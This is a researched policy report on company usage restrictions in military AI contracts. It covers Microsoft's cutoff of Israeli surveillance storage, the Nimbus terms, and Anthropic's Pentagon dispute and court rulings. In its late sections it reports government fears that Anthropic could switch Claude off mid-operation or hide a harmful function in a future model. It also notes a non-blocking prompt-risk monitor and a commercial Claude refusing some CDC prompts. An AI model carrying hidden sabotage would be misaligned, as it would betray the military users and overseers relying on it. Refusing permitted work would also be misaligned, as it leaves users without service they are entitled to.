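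This method could support a suspicion but was unlikely to show what the recordings contained or how officers used them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, said the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not see because of its privacy commitments. The critical shareholders replied that the Guardian had also used internal Microsoft documents, which the first review could have found.

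They also questioned the choice of law firm. Covington had worked for Microsoft for years, and Smith, who oversees the company's human rights commitments, was once a partner there. That is a fair objection to calling the review independent, but the firm's findings went against what Microsoft had announced in May.

### What Microsoft switched off

In a message to employees on September 25, 2025, which Microsoft published, Smith announced that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI services. He presented this as the company's decision and did not mention the board. He said Microsoft was not a government and, like every company, decided what to offer its customers.

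Microsoft based the decision on its ordinary terms of service, which include its Acceptable Use Policy and a code of conduct for its AI services. Both apply to every customer and prohibit uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. Anthropic had negotiated a special ban with the Pentagon, but Microsoft had no such agreement with Israel. Microsoft could rely on its usage policy because the ministry had bought on the company's terms rather than the ministry's own.

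Microsoft could act without first proving a breach in court. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, the company told the ministry what it was disabling and gave officials a chance to show that their use complied with the terms. Microsoft did not report their answer.

Most of the relationship continued. Microsoft still protected Israel's networks against cyberattacks and supplied the ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation. It did not disclose how many subscriptions it had disabled. For comparison, Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) refers to at least 635 active Microsoft subscriptions with the Israeli military.

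### Protesters and shareholders

In August 2025, between the Guardian's story and the cutoff, workers, former employees and local activists set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Late that month protesters occupied Smith's office, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Microsoft fired four workers who took part in protests. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which is campaigning against the company's current practices, thinks the firings look retaliatory and may deter other employees from reporting misuse. The group also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft asked the FBI for help tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza".

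The protests had some effect, since Microsoft said its first review was partly a response to employees' concerns. But that review cleared the company, and Microsoft opened the second only after reporters made precise allegations. Employees may have contributed more as sources than as protesters, since the Guardian and its partners relied on internal documents and on 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence.

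Shareholders had less to do with the cutoff. On July 1, 2025, 59 of them filed a proposal asking Microsoft to report on how well it detects customers' use of its technology in human rights abuses. They filed it before the phone recordings became public, so it may have added to the pressure. The proposal was voted down in December, more than two months after Smith's announcement, with just over 26 percent support.

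A similar proposal is up for a vote at Microsoft's annual meeting on December 8, 2026. Its backers hold more than $300 million in shares, almost four times what the 2025 group held but still a tiny fraction of the company. Microsoft will let shareholders file such proposals through 2027, even though the Securities and Exchange Commission is moving to end federal oversight of these votes, according to Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*.

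### What Microsoft changed in 2026

In May 2026 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after the parent company investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance division had reportedly left too, and Microsoft France took over temporarily. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Microsoft wanted to find out whether its Israeli office had been open about how the military used its systems. The company was also concerned about legal exposure in Europe, where some of the data had been stored.

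Microsoft did not mention these departures in its June summary. It reported that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and it listed five improvements:

- A stricter review of national security work before Microsoft signs a contract.
- A review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries.
- Periodic checks of its policies as a project or a conflict changes.
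- More guidance for employees on what customers may do with its products.
- A channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The first and last of these address weaknesses in 2025, when Microsoft learned of the problem late and from outsiders. But the summary includes few results. Microsoft did not say whether the recordings had helped the military choose targets, the most serious allegation, and it set few deadlines for the changes. In August 2026 protest organizers were still demanding that Microsoft end all work for the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

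### The Nimbus contract

Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract, Google and Amazon provide cloud and AI services to Israeli government bodies, including the military. The contract initially runs for seven years, but according to an internal Google report, Israel can extend it to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away."

Google's executives knew before they bid that they would have little control. In December 2020 a company lawyer, Edward du Boulay, warned them that Google would have to accept a non-negotiable contract that Israel could change unilaterally. His email appeared in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). A month later, staff wrote in a risk assessment that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the services and might find it hard to prevent uses that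 damaged the company.

According to the same assessment, a data center in Israel might bring Google $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and other private customers. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military. The assessment noted that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the contract knowing these risks, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google's 2018 ban on surveillance technology that violated international norms was still in force at the time.

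In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract (republished by The Wire as *No restrictions and a secret wink*). Under the leaked terms, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if they change their policies or Israel breaches their terms of service. If they cut off or limited access, they would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to the "any lawful use" term that the Pentagon later demanded, except that the standard is Israeli law.

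The contract would also require the companies to alert Israel if a foreign court ordered them to hand over Israel's data and forbade them to disclose the order. They would do this by sending Israel a small payment that encodes the telephone dialing code of the court's country. An order from the United States (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels, and one from Italy (+39) would mean 3,900. If even that signal would break the court's order, the company would have to pay 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials acknowledged in the documents that the arrangement might conflict with American law.

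Google told the reporters that it had been "very clear" about what Nimbus was for and which policies governed it, and that any suggestion of illegal activity was false. It declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around lawful confidentiality orders, did not discuss customers without their consent, and did not have "visibility into their workloads." Israel's Finance Ministry said the idea that it made companies break the law was baseless. It would not disclose the contract terms, but said both suppliers had "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's vital interests.

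Google has also said repeatedly that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and Acceptable Use Policy. According to the Finance Ministry's published overview of the contract, however, only an "adjusted" version of the terms of service applies. Google may be right about the policy, which The Intercept reports that Israel did accept. But according to Google's own internal account, any conflict between its terms and the government's requirements is resolved in the government's favor. When reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether the companies could ever end the service, he said the tender requirements did not allow it.

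### Enforcing a restriction after the contract is signed

Microsoft also sought the Nimbus contract but reportedly lost partly because Google and Amazon were willing to accept Israel's conditions. Its contracts with the ministry remained separate, so it could still act on its usage policy in 2025. If the leaked terms are accurate, Google and Amazon could respond to the same evidence only by persuading Israel to stop or by breaching the contract.

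Microsoft's right to enforce its usage restrictions did not help it much until it knew how Azure was being used. According to press reports, Unit 8200 had been storing calls on Azure for about three years. Security clearances can make it harder for a company to learn how its services are used. Google set up a team of Israeli staff with clearances to receive information that they could not share with the company. The Guardian reported that an investigation at Microsoft examined whether employees in Israel felt torn between the company and the military.

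The cutoff probably did not end the surveillance. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, where the Nimbus terms would prevent Amazon from refusing them. Microsoft stopped contributing to a use it prohibited, which is what a usage restriction can realistically achieve when the customer has another supplier.

Israel had good reason to want the Nimbus terms. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described Microsoft's action as a private "kill switch" on a state surveillance program. A government at war can't easily let a foreign company disable an intelligence system based on press reports and billing records, without a court hearing. Israeli officials had written that they wanted to avoid a supplier deciding that a customer was "causing them damage" and cutting off service. The approval rule in President Trump's 2026 memorandum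 responds to the same fear.

But the Nimbus terms go further than they need to in order to keep the service running. Israel could have asked for a long notice period, or for a neutral arbitrator to decide whether it had broken the rules. Either would have protected its operations from a sudden shutdown and left Google and Amazon some way to enforce their policies.

Microsoft may also have lost business because of its enforcement. Globes reported in May 2026 that the ministry's technology units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. Some of that shift would probably have happened anyway, since Israel created Nimbus to move government data onto Google's and Amazon's clouds.

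## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Pentagon officials read the restrictions in Anthropic's contracts, disliked them and asked the company to remove them. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon ever broke those restrictions, whereas Microsoft learned from reporters that the Israeli military was breaking its rules.

The public knows more about this negotiation than about Google's or Microsoft's because Anthropic sued. The government filed months of emails between Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

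### What Anthropic had already allowed

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. That year Anthropic loosened its usage policy for selected agencies, and by November it had partnered with Palantir and Amazon, which already ran approved systems for government work.

In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov through these partners' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret clearance while its usage restrictions were in force. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the department's work.

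By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers was much looser than the commercial one. It let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Lin found that it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", the court's phrase for the use of fully autonomous weapons.

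It is less clear what else the policy prohibited at first. In a podcast interview transcribed in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), Michael described reading the contracts when he took over the Pentagon's AI work. He recalled "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on using Claude for battlefield management and for defense against a missile attack. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second lawsuit, Anthropic acknowledges that the government version of its policy banned the two disputed uses "among other things", so Michael may well have read a longer list of bans than the one the company later defended.

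The restrictions worked only as contract terms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivery. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see its scores. Lin's finding that the two limits were purely contractual rests on sworn testimony that the government did not contest. That makes it better evidence than Fortune's (2026) report, published during the dispute, that the company had also built the limits into its models.

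### The demand for all lawful uses

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the internal platform that the Pentagon later launched with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

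At a meeting on December 4, Michael tested the ban on autonomous weapons with hypothetical emergencies. By his account, he first described a swarm of drones approaching a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, with AI picking out the decoys and pointing a laser at the real drones. He says Anthropic's side thought they could work something out. He then described a Chinese hypersonic missile that would leave about two minutes to respond, and says the answer, given in front of 20 people, was "call me". In a sworn declaration, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to phone in real time for permission to make an exception.

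An Anthropic spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said that every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defense (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage restrictions.

Both accounts could be mostly true, since an executive can answer a hypothetical question poorly while his lawyers draft a sensible exception. The drafts matter more than the conversation, and Lin found nothing in them that would have required a commander to ask permission. But Michael had identified a real problem with banning named uses. As a Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Missile defense got an exception because someone thought of it in advance, and a future emergency might not have one.

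### Hegseth's instruction and the January emails

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He put the instruction under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The rule covered all suppliers, which made it harder for Michael to exempt one. In a speech at SpaceX the same month, Hegseth dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", PBS reported.

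*Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled for weeks, partly because Amodei had been ill in December. Michael wrote to him on January 14, hoping that Anthropic had a "revised POV". The next day Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the limits the company wanted. He said the limits came from what Anthropic knew about how its models behaved and failed, and that he was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations.

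Michael thought the proposal was "just not workable". The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that he offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles" and told Amodei that the Pentagon did not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. He had a point, since a missile that shoots down other missiles may also be able to shoot down aircraft. But the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 draws a similar distinction, exempting some defensive systems from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

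In another email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses. Amodei replied to such arguments that the law was part of the problem, because it permits some domestic surveillance. The disagreement was clear by January, and more careful drafting was unlikely to resolve it.

### Claude and the Venezuela operation

On January 3, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The military used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). An Anthropic employee then asked Palantir about Claude's role. Albergotti reported that a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

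The incident damaged the relationship even though neither side claimed the operation had broken the contract. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials began to worry that Anthropic did not support their aims. Michael later cited the question as a reason for distrusting it, though he maintained that the contract clearly allowed the use.

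Lin found that the government's records did not show whether the employee had asked about Claude's performance, the law or the morality of the raid. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei told it that he had no objection. The evidence that Anthropic tried to interfere is therefore weak. Still, an officer planning a dangerous operation might reasonably be alarmed if a supplier asked questions about it, even if the supplier meant no criticism.

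The dispute was public by the end of January. eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications* (2026) covered it on January 30, citing people familiar with the talks. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. He and Michael both complained in their emails about the "noise".

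They kept working on the text. On February 15 Amodei wrote to Michael, copying Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. He said that some of the company's intent had perhaps been lost in the exchange of legal language (Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026)).

### The meeting of February 24

Amodei and Heck met Hegseth and Michael in Washington on February 24. Lin accepted Heck's account of the meeting because the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. Amodei repeated that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defense.

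Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other federal agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude helps explain the threats. Few other models were available on classified networks. Elon Musk's xAI had recently agreed to supply its Grok model there, and the Pentagon was hurrying its talks with OpenAI and Google. But a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Claude was ahead in several military applications, including offensive cyber operations. An official said the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now" (Axios). Michael later said that Hegseth needed time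 to bring in other suppliers.

The Pentagon could have enforced its principle more easily by canceling the contract and publicly explaining why, as *Anthropic and the DoW* argued. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, so the handover could have been gradual. But canceling would have left the Pentagon without its preferred model and put less pressure on other companies considering their own restrictions.

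### The last drafts and the refusal

The day before Hegseth announced the designation, Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's latest wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines", according to The Next Web.

One disputed clause may have concerned data bought in bulk. Coinlive summarized an internal memo in which Amodei said that the Pentagon had asked, near the end of the talks, to delete a provision on the bulk collection and analysis of data. This is a secondhand account of one side's version. If it is accurate, the talks stalled over the kind of surveillance that current law is least likely to prevent, where agencies buy commercial records on Americans and use AI to combine them.

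Amodei (2026) publicly refused the demand on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept it. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers, and he promised a smooth handover if it replaced Anthropic. Until then, he said, Claude would remain available on the terms Anthropic had proposed.

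He also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. A supplier can be both, and relying heavily on a company you distrust is a good reason to worry. But the proposed remedies conflict, because the government can't coherently exclude a product that might be sabotaged and also force the same company to keep supplying it for sensitive work.

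Michael responded that Amodei is "a liar and has a God-complex", according to Gizmodo. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation. The Pentagon also canceled the $200 million agreement.

Michael and Amodei kept exchanging drafts after that. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, Amodei said publicly that the two sides had been having productive conversations about ways to work together within Anthropic's two exceptions. Michael then posted that there was no active negotiation, Fortune (2026) reported. The emails suggest that the two men thought they could resolve their differences, but do not show that either side had given up its main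 demand.

### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defense. He considered partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, already vital. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

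Anthropic was concerned that an error by Claude could kill American troops or civilians. All large language models sometimes make mistakes their developers did not expect, and Lin noted that the risk grows when a model acts with little human supervision. A person who approves each attack can catch some of these errors. Amodei also argued in an interview that constitutional protections depend partly on soldiers being able to disobey illegal orders, which a swarm of autonomous drones would carry out.

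The Pentagon had a reasonable answer on reliability, which was that it tests its own weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires reliable performance under realistic conditions, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for use. Anthropic might know of weaknesses that those tests miss, but it could have warned the Pentagon about them without insisting on a ban. The company's case therefore depends partly on how far one trusts the Pentagon to heed such warnings when it badly wants a weapon.

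Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was mostly about the law. He argued that using AI to combine purchased records into a picture of anyone's life was legal only because the law had not kept up. In an interview quoted by Zeale, he asked whether technology would be allowed to "make a mockery of the Fourth Amendment".

He also had a technical concern about surveillance. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could fix that problem but would worsen the legal one, because they would also be better at surveillance.

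Anthropic told the court that dropping limits it considered essential would undermine the company's founding purpose. It also said that, as far as it knew, the two restrictions had never obstructed a military operation. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it was in a poor position to know. But the only obstruction the government repeatedly cited in court was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, where an ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem.

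### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's central argument was that companies should not control military decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions, according to Fortune (2026). Michael argued in private that the government should have the final say over how it used the technology, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth wrote on February 27 that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power" over military operations, Liang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*.

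Officials insisted that they were not seeking permission for any particular use. One told Albergotti that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used", and that the Pentagon had to obey American law regardless of Anthropic's policy. On this view, Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary where the law already applied, and the company had no legitimate basis for imposing others.

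Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the military where it may fly the planes it buys. The comparison works better against the surveillance ban, which is closer to telling the customer where to fly, than against the weapons restriction. Aircraft makers do tell customers how fast and how heavily loaded their planes can safely fly, and Anthropic's warning about unreliable weapons resembles that kind of limit, although the military can decide to exceed it.

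The Pentagon's most persuasive argument is about emergencies, when a commander may have two minutes to stop a missile. That argument has little to do with surveillance, because an agency that wants to analyze purchased data on millions of Americans usually has time to consult a lawyer or ask Congress to change the law.

CDR Salamander, who once planned operations at the NATO-led force's headquarters in Kabul, compared Anthropic's restrictions to the limits that governments put on their troops in Afghanistan. He described a district with 2,500 allied soldiers of whom only 100 could go on combat missions, because other governments did not let their troops leave the base. A planner who must remember what each unit is allowed to do can make mistakes or lose time. Two restrictions cause a much smaller problem than 25 pages of them, but the problem would grow if every supplier wrote its own list.

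The word "veto" could also mislead, since Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a use. But the restrictions were binding contract terms, so an officer who followed the rules would have had to refuse a forbidden use even if Anthropic never found out.

Michael also worried about the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution, which describes how the model should behave. Michael argued that the constitution and the company's culture could give Claude a "policy bias", and said he did not want Lockheed Martin using Claude to design weapons for him (Semafor). Removing the two restrictions from the contract would not have resolved this concern, because Claude's training would have stayed the same.

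Michael held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to disclosures described by The Next Web, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution. His stock does not explain the whole dispute, since the rule on lawful use came from Hegseth and applied to every supplier.

### Who decided at Anthropic

Amodei ran the negotiation for Anthropic. He exchanged the emails with Michael, led the delegation on February 24 and issued the refusal in his own name. Heck attended the meeting and received a copy of at least one email. According to AIChief, she had worked on the National Security Council in the Obama White House. She and Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads Anthropic's public sector work, later gave sworn testimony about the talks.

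In her statement of the facts, Lin names only Amodei and Heck as taking part in the negotiations for Anthropic. Neither she nor Anthropic, in its own account, mentions a vote by the company's board or any involvement of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Neither says whether Amodei consulted his co-founders.

This silence is weak evidence that Amodei acted alone. The lawsuits were about whether the government had broken the law, so Anthropic had little reason to file board minutes. Directors would normally want to hear about a threat to exclude their company from federal business. They also had time to intervene, because Anthropic had held the same position since the fall and the ultimatum only set a deadline for its answer. Amodei announced the decision, and nobody with power over him is known to have reversed it.

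### What the two restrictions left open

The two restrictions covered a small part of what a military does with AI. Anthropic did not object to the military using Claude to study foreign targets, plan attacks or hack enemy networks. It also accepted Claude's use with partly autonomous weapons and in automated missile defense. The surveillance ban covered spying on Americans but not lawful intelligence work on foreigners.

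The war with Iran, which began on February 28, showed how much this allowed. Claude was reportedly running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of the project Google had left. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International says the strike killed 156 people, including 120 children, and was unlawful.

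In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the Minab strike, but that such use would not have violated Anthropic's restrictions. He stressed that a human makes the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Amodei was right about the terms. A system that suggests a target to an officer, who then orders the strike, is not a fully autonomous weapon, and the people in Minab were not Americans. But his remark also shows how little the restriction on weapons required, since a person had to make the decision but no standard governed how carefully that person checked the target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people share the work, so each target may get much more time than that, but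 officers under such pressure could easily come to approve whatever the software suggests.

The reliability argument applies here too. If Claude makes errors that could kill civilians when it controls a weapon, it can make the same errors when it helps choose a target. Anthropic relied on human review to catch these errors but had no way to check whether the review worked. Its chief executive could not find out whether the company's model had played a part in one of the worst strikes of the war.

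The Pentagon said in September 2026 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed Claude from Maven. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons no longer affects Maven, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack.

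## The supply chain risk designation and the court rulings

The government answered Anthropic's refusal with four measures between February 27 and March 3, 2026. President Trump gave an order to all federal agencies, Hegseth gave one to military contractors, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Each measure relied on a different legal power, though officials often spoke of them as a single ban. Two courts have since ruled on the measures and disagreed.

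### What each measure could reach

Trump acted first, using social media to order agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on February 27. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the six-month phaseout. Evidence before the Northern District of California shows that agencies began complying the same day. GSA suspended Claude on its government-wide AI platform, and State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

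An agency may lawfully end a contract or pick another supplier. Procurement rules also let it suspend or debar a contractor, but only through set procedures. Whether a president can permanently ban one company from all federal work is less clear. Anthropic argued only briefly that Trump had no such power, and Judge Rita Lin held that it had not proved the point.

A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have made Amazon choose between selling cloud services to the Pentagon and hosting Claude for private customers. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such an order. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what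 he wrote. She declined, partly because the Pentagon could enforce the order quietly by giving future contracts to companies that obeyed it.

The two statutes give the Pentagon narrower powers. In 2010, fearing attacks through the global trade in computer equipment, Congress passed the law that became 10 U.S.C. § 3252. It lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those that run weapons or carry military commands. The secretary must find that there is a risk an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

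The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018 and is broader. Any agency head can use it, it covers more kinds of information technology, and the threat may come from "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. An agency can refuse to buy from the supplier and can stop its contractors from using the supplier in work for that agency. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, though it can postpone both if national security urgently requires it, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains.

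Neither statute lets the Pentagon control what its contractors do for other customers. A company that builds radar for the Air Force may have to keep Claude out of the radar project, but it can still use Claude to answer questions from airlines.

The Pentagon prepared the legal case for the designations within a few days of February 27. On March 2, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page memorandum on the risks, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. Anthropic received notice the next day but did not receive the written determination under the 2018 law until March 19.

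### The California lawsuit

Anthropic filed in two courts on March 9 because Congress allows only the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review an exclusion under § 4713. It challenged the other three measures in federal court in San Francisco, where Lin heard those challenges.

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked those three measures while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

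On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She decided the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

The main claim was retaliation, because the First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for speaking on public matters. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for such speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic began engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for classified work.

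The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not accept this. The private talks had stayed respectful, and no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael was still telling Amodei that they were close to a deal.

Michael's memorandum is the best evidence for her conclusion, because he used it to justify the designation and included Anthropic's conduct in the press among his reasons. The timing is weaker evidence, because the dispute became public as the negotiations were failing and officials could have been reacting to either. Michael also gave reasons unrelated to the press, including the restrictions themselves and an Anthropic employee's question about the use of Claude in a military operation.

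Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Under the Fifth Amendment, officials generally have to hear from a company before they label it a security threat and take away its right to compete for federal work. They can act first in an emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but she saw no emergency here. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. In that case, the Chinese company Hesai had challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a "Chinese military company", and the court had required notice and a chance to respond.

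The designation under § 3252 failed for other reasons too. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had not told Congress what less intrusive measures he had considered. Pentagon regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because the requirements were central to the decision and Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

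The judge gave Anthropic only part of what it wanted. On one claim, she ruled for several agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because they had not clearly made final decisions to stop using Claude. The government also remained free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticized the ruling. He also filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that invoking national security should not end a court's review, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. His objection supports the Pentagon's right to replace Anthropic, but it is a weaker justification for Hegseth's order to contractors, which covered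 work unrelated to the military.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its "redlines". On March 17 he swore that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to do something of the kind. In a second sworn statement a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.

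The original claim was hard to defend because, according to Anthropic's evidence, the company cannot enter the system, alter the model or shut it down after supplying it to the Pentagon or one of its contractors. Nor can it send out a patch, as a maker of ordinary software might. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before deciding whether to install it. Lin noted that the government offered nothing to contradict this.

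The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future model by hiding a harmful function in it. This concern was more reasonable than the fear of remote control, because tests can miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. But many software suppliers could do the same in an update. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect.

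That left trust as the only reason to single out Anthropic. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential saboteur by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract. If it did, the Pentagon could use the label against any company it found difficult, and the conditions Congress attached to the power would mean little. She also noted that Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do.

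### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while the case was pending. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

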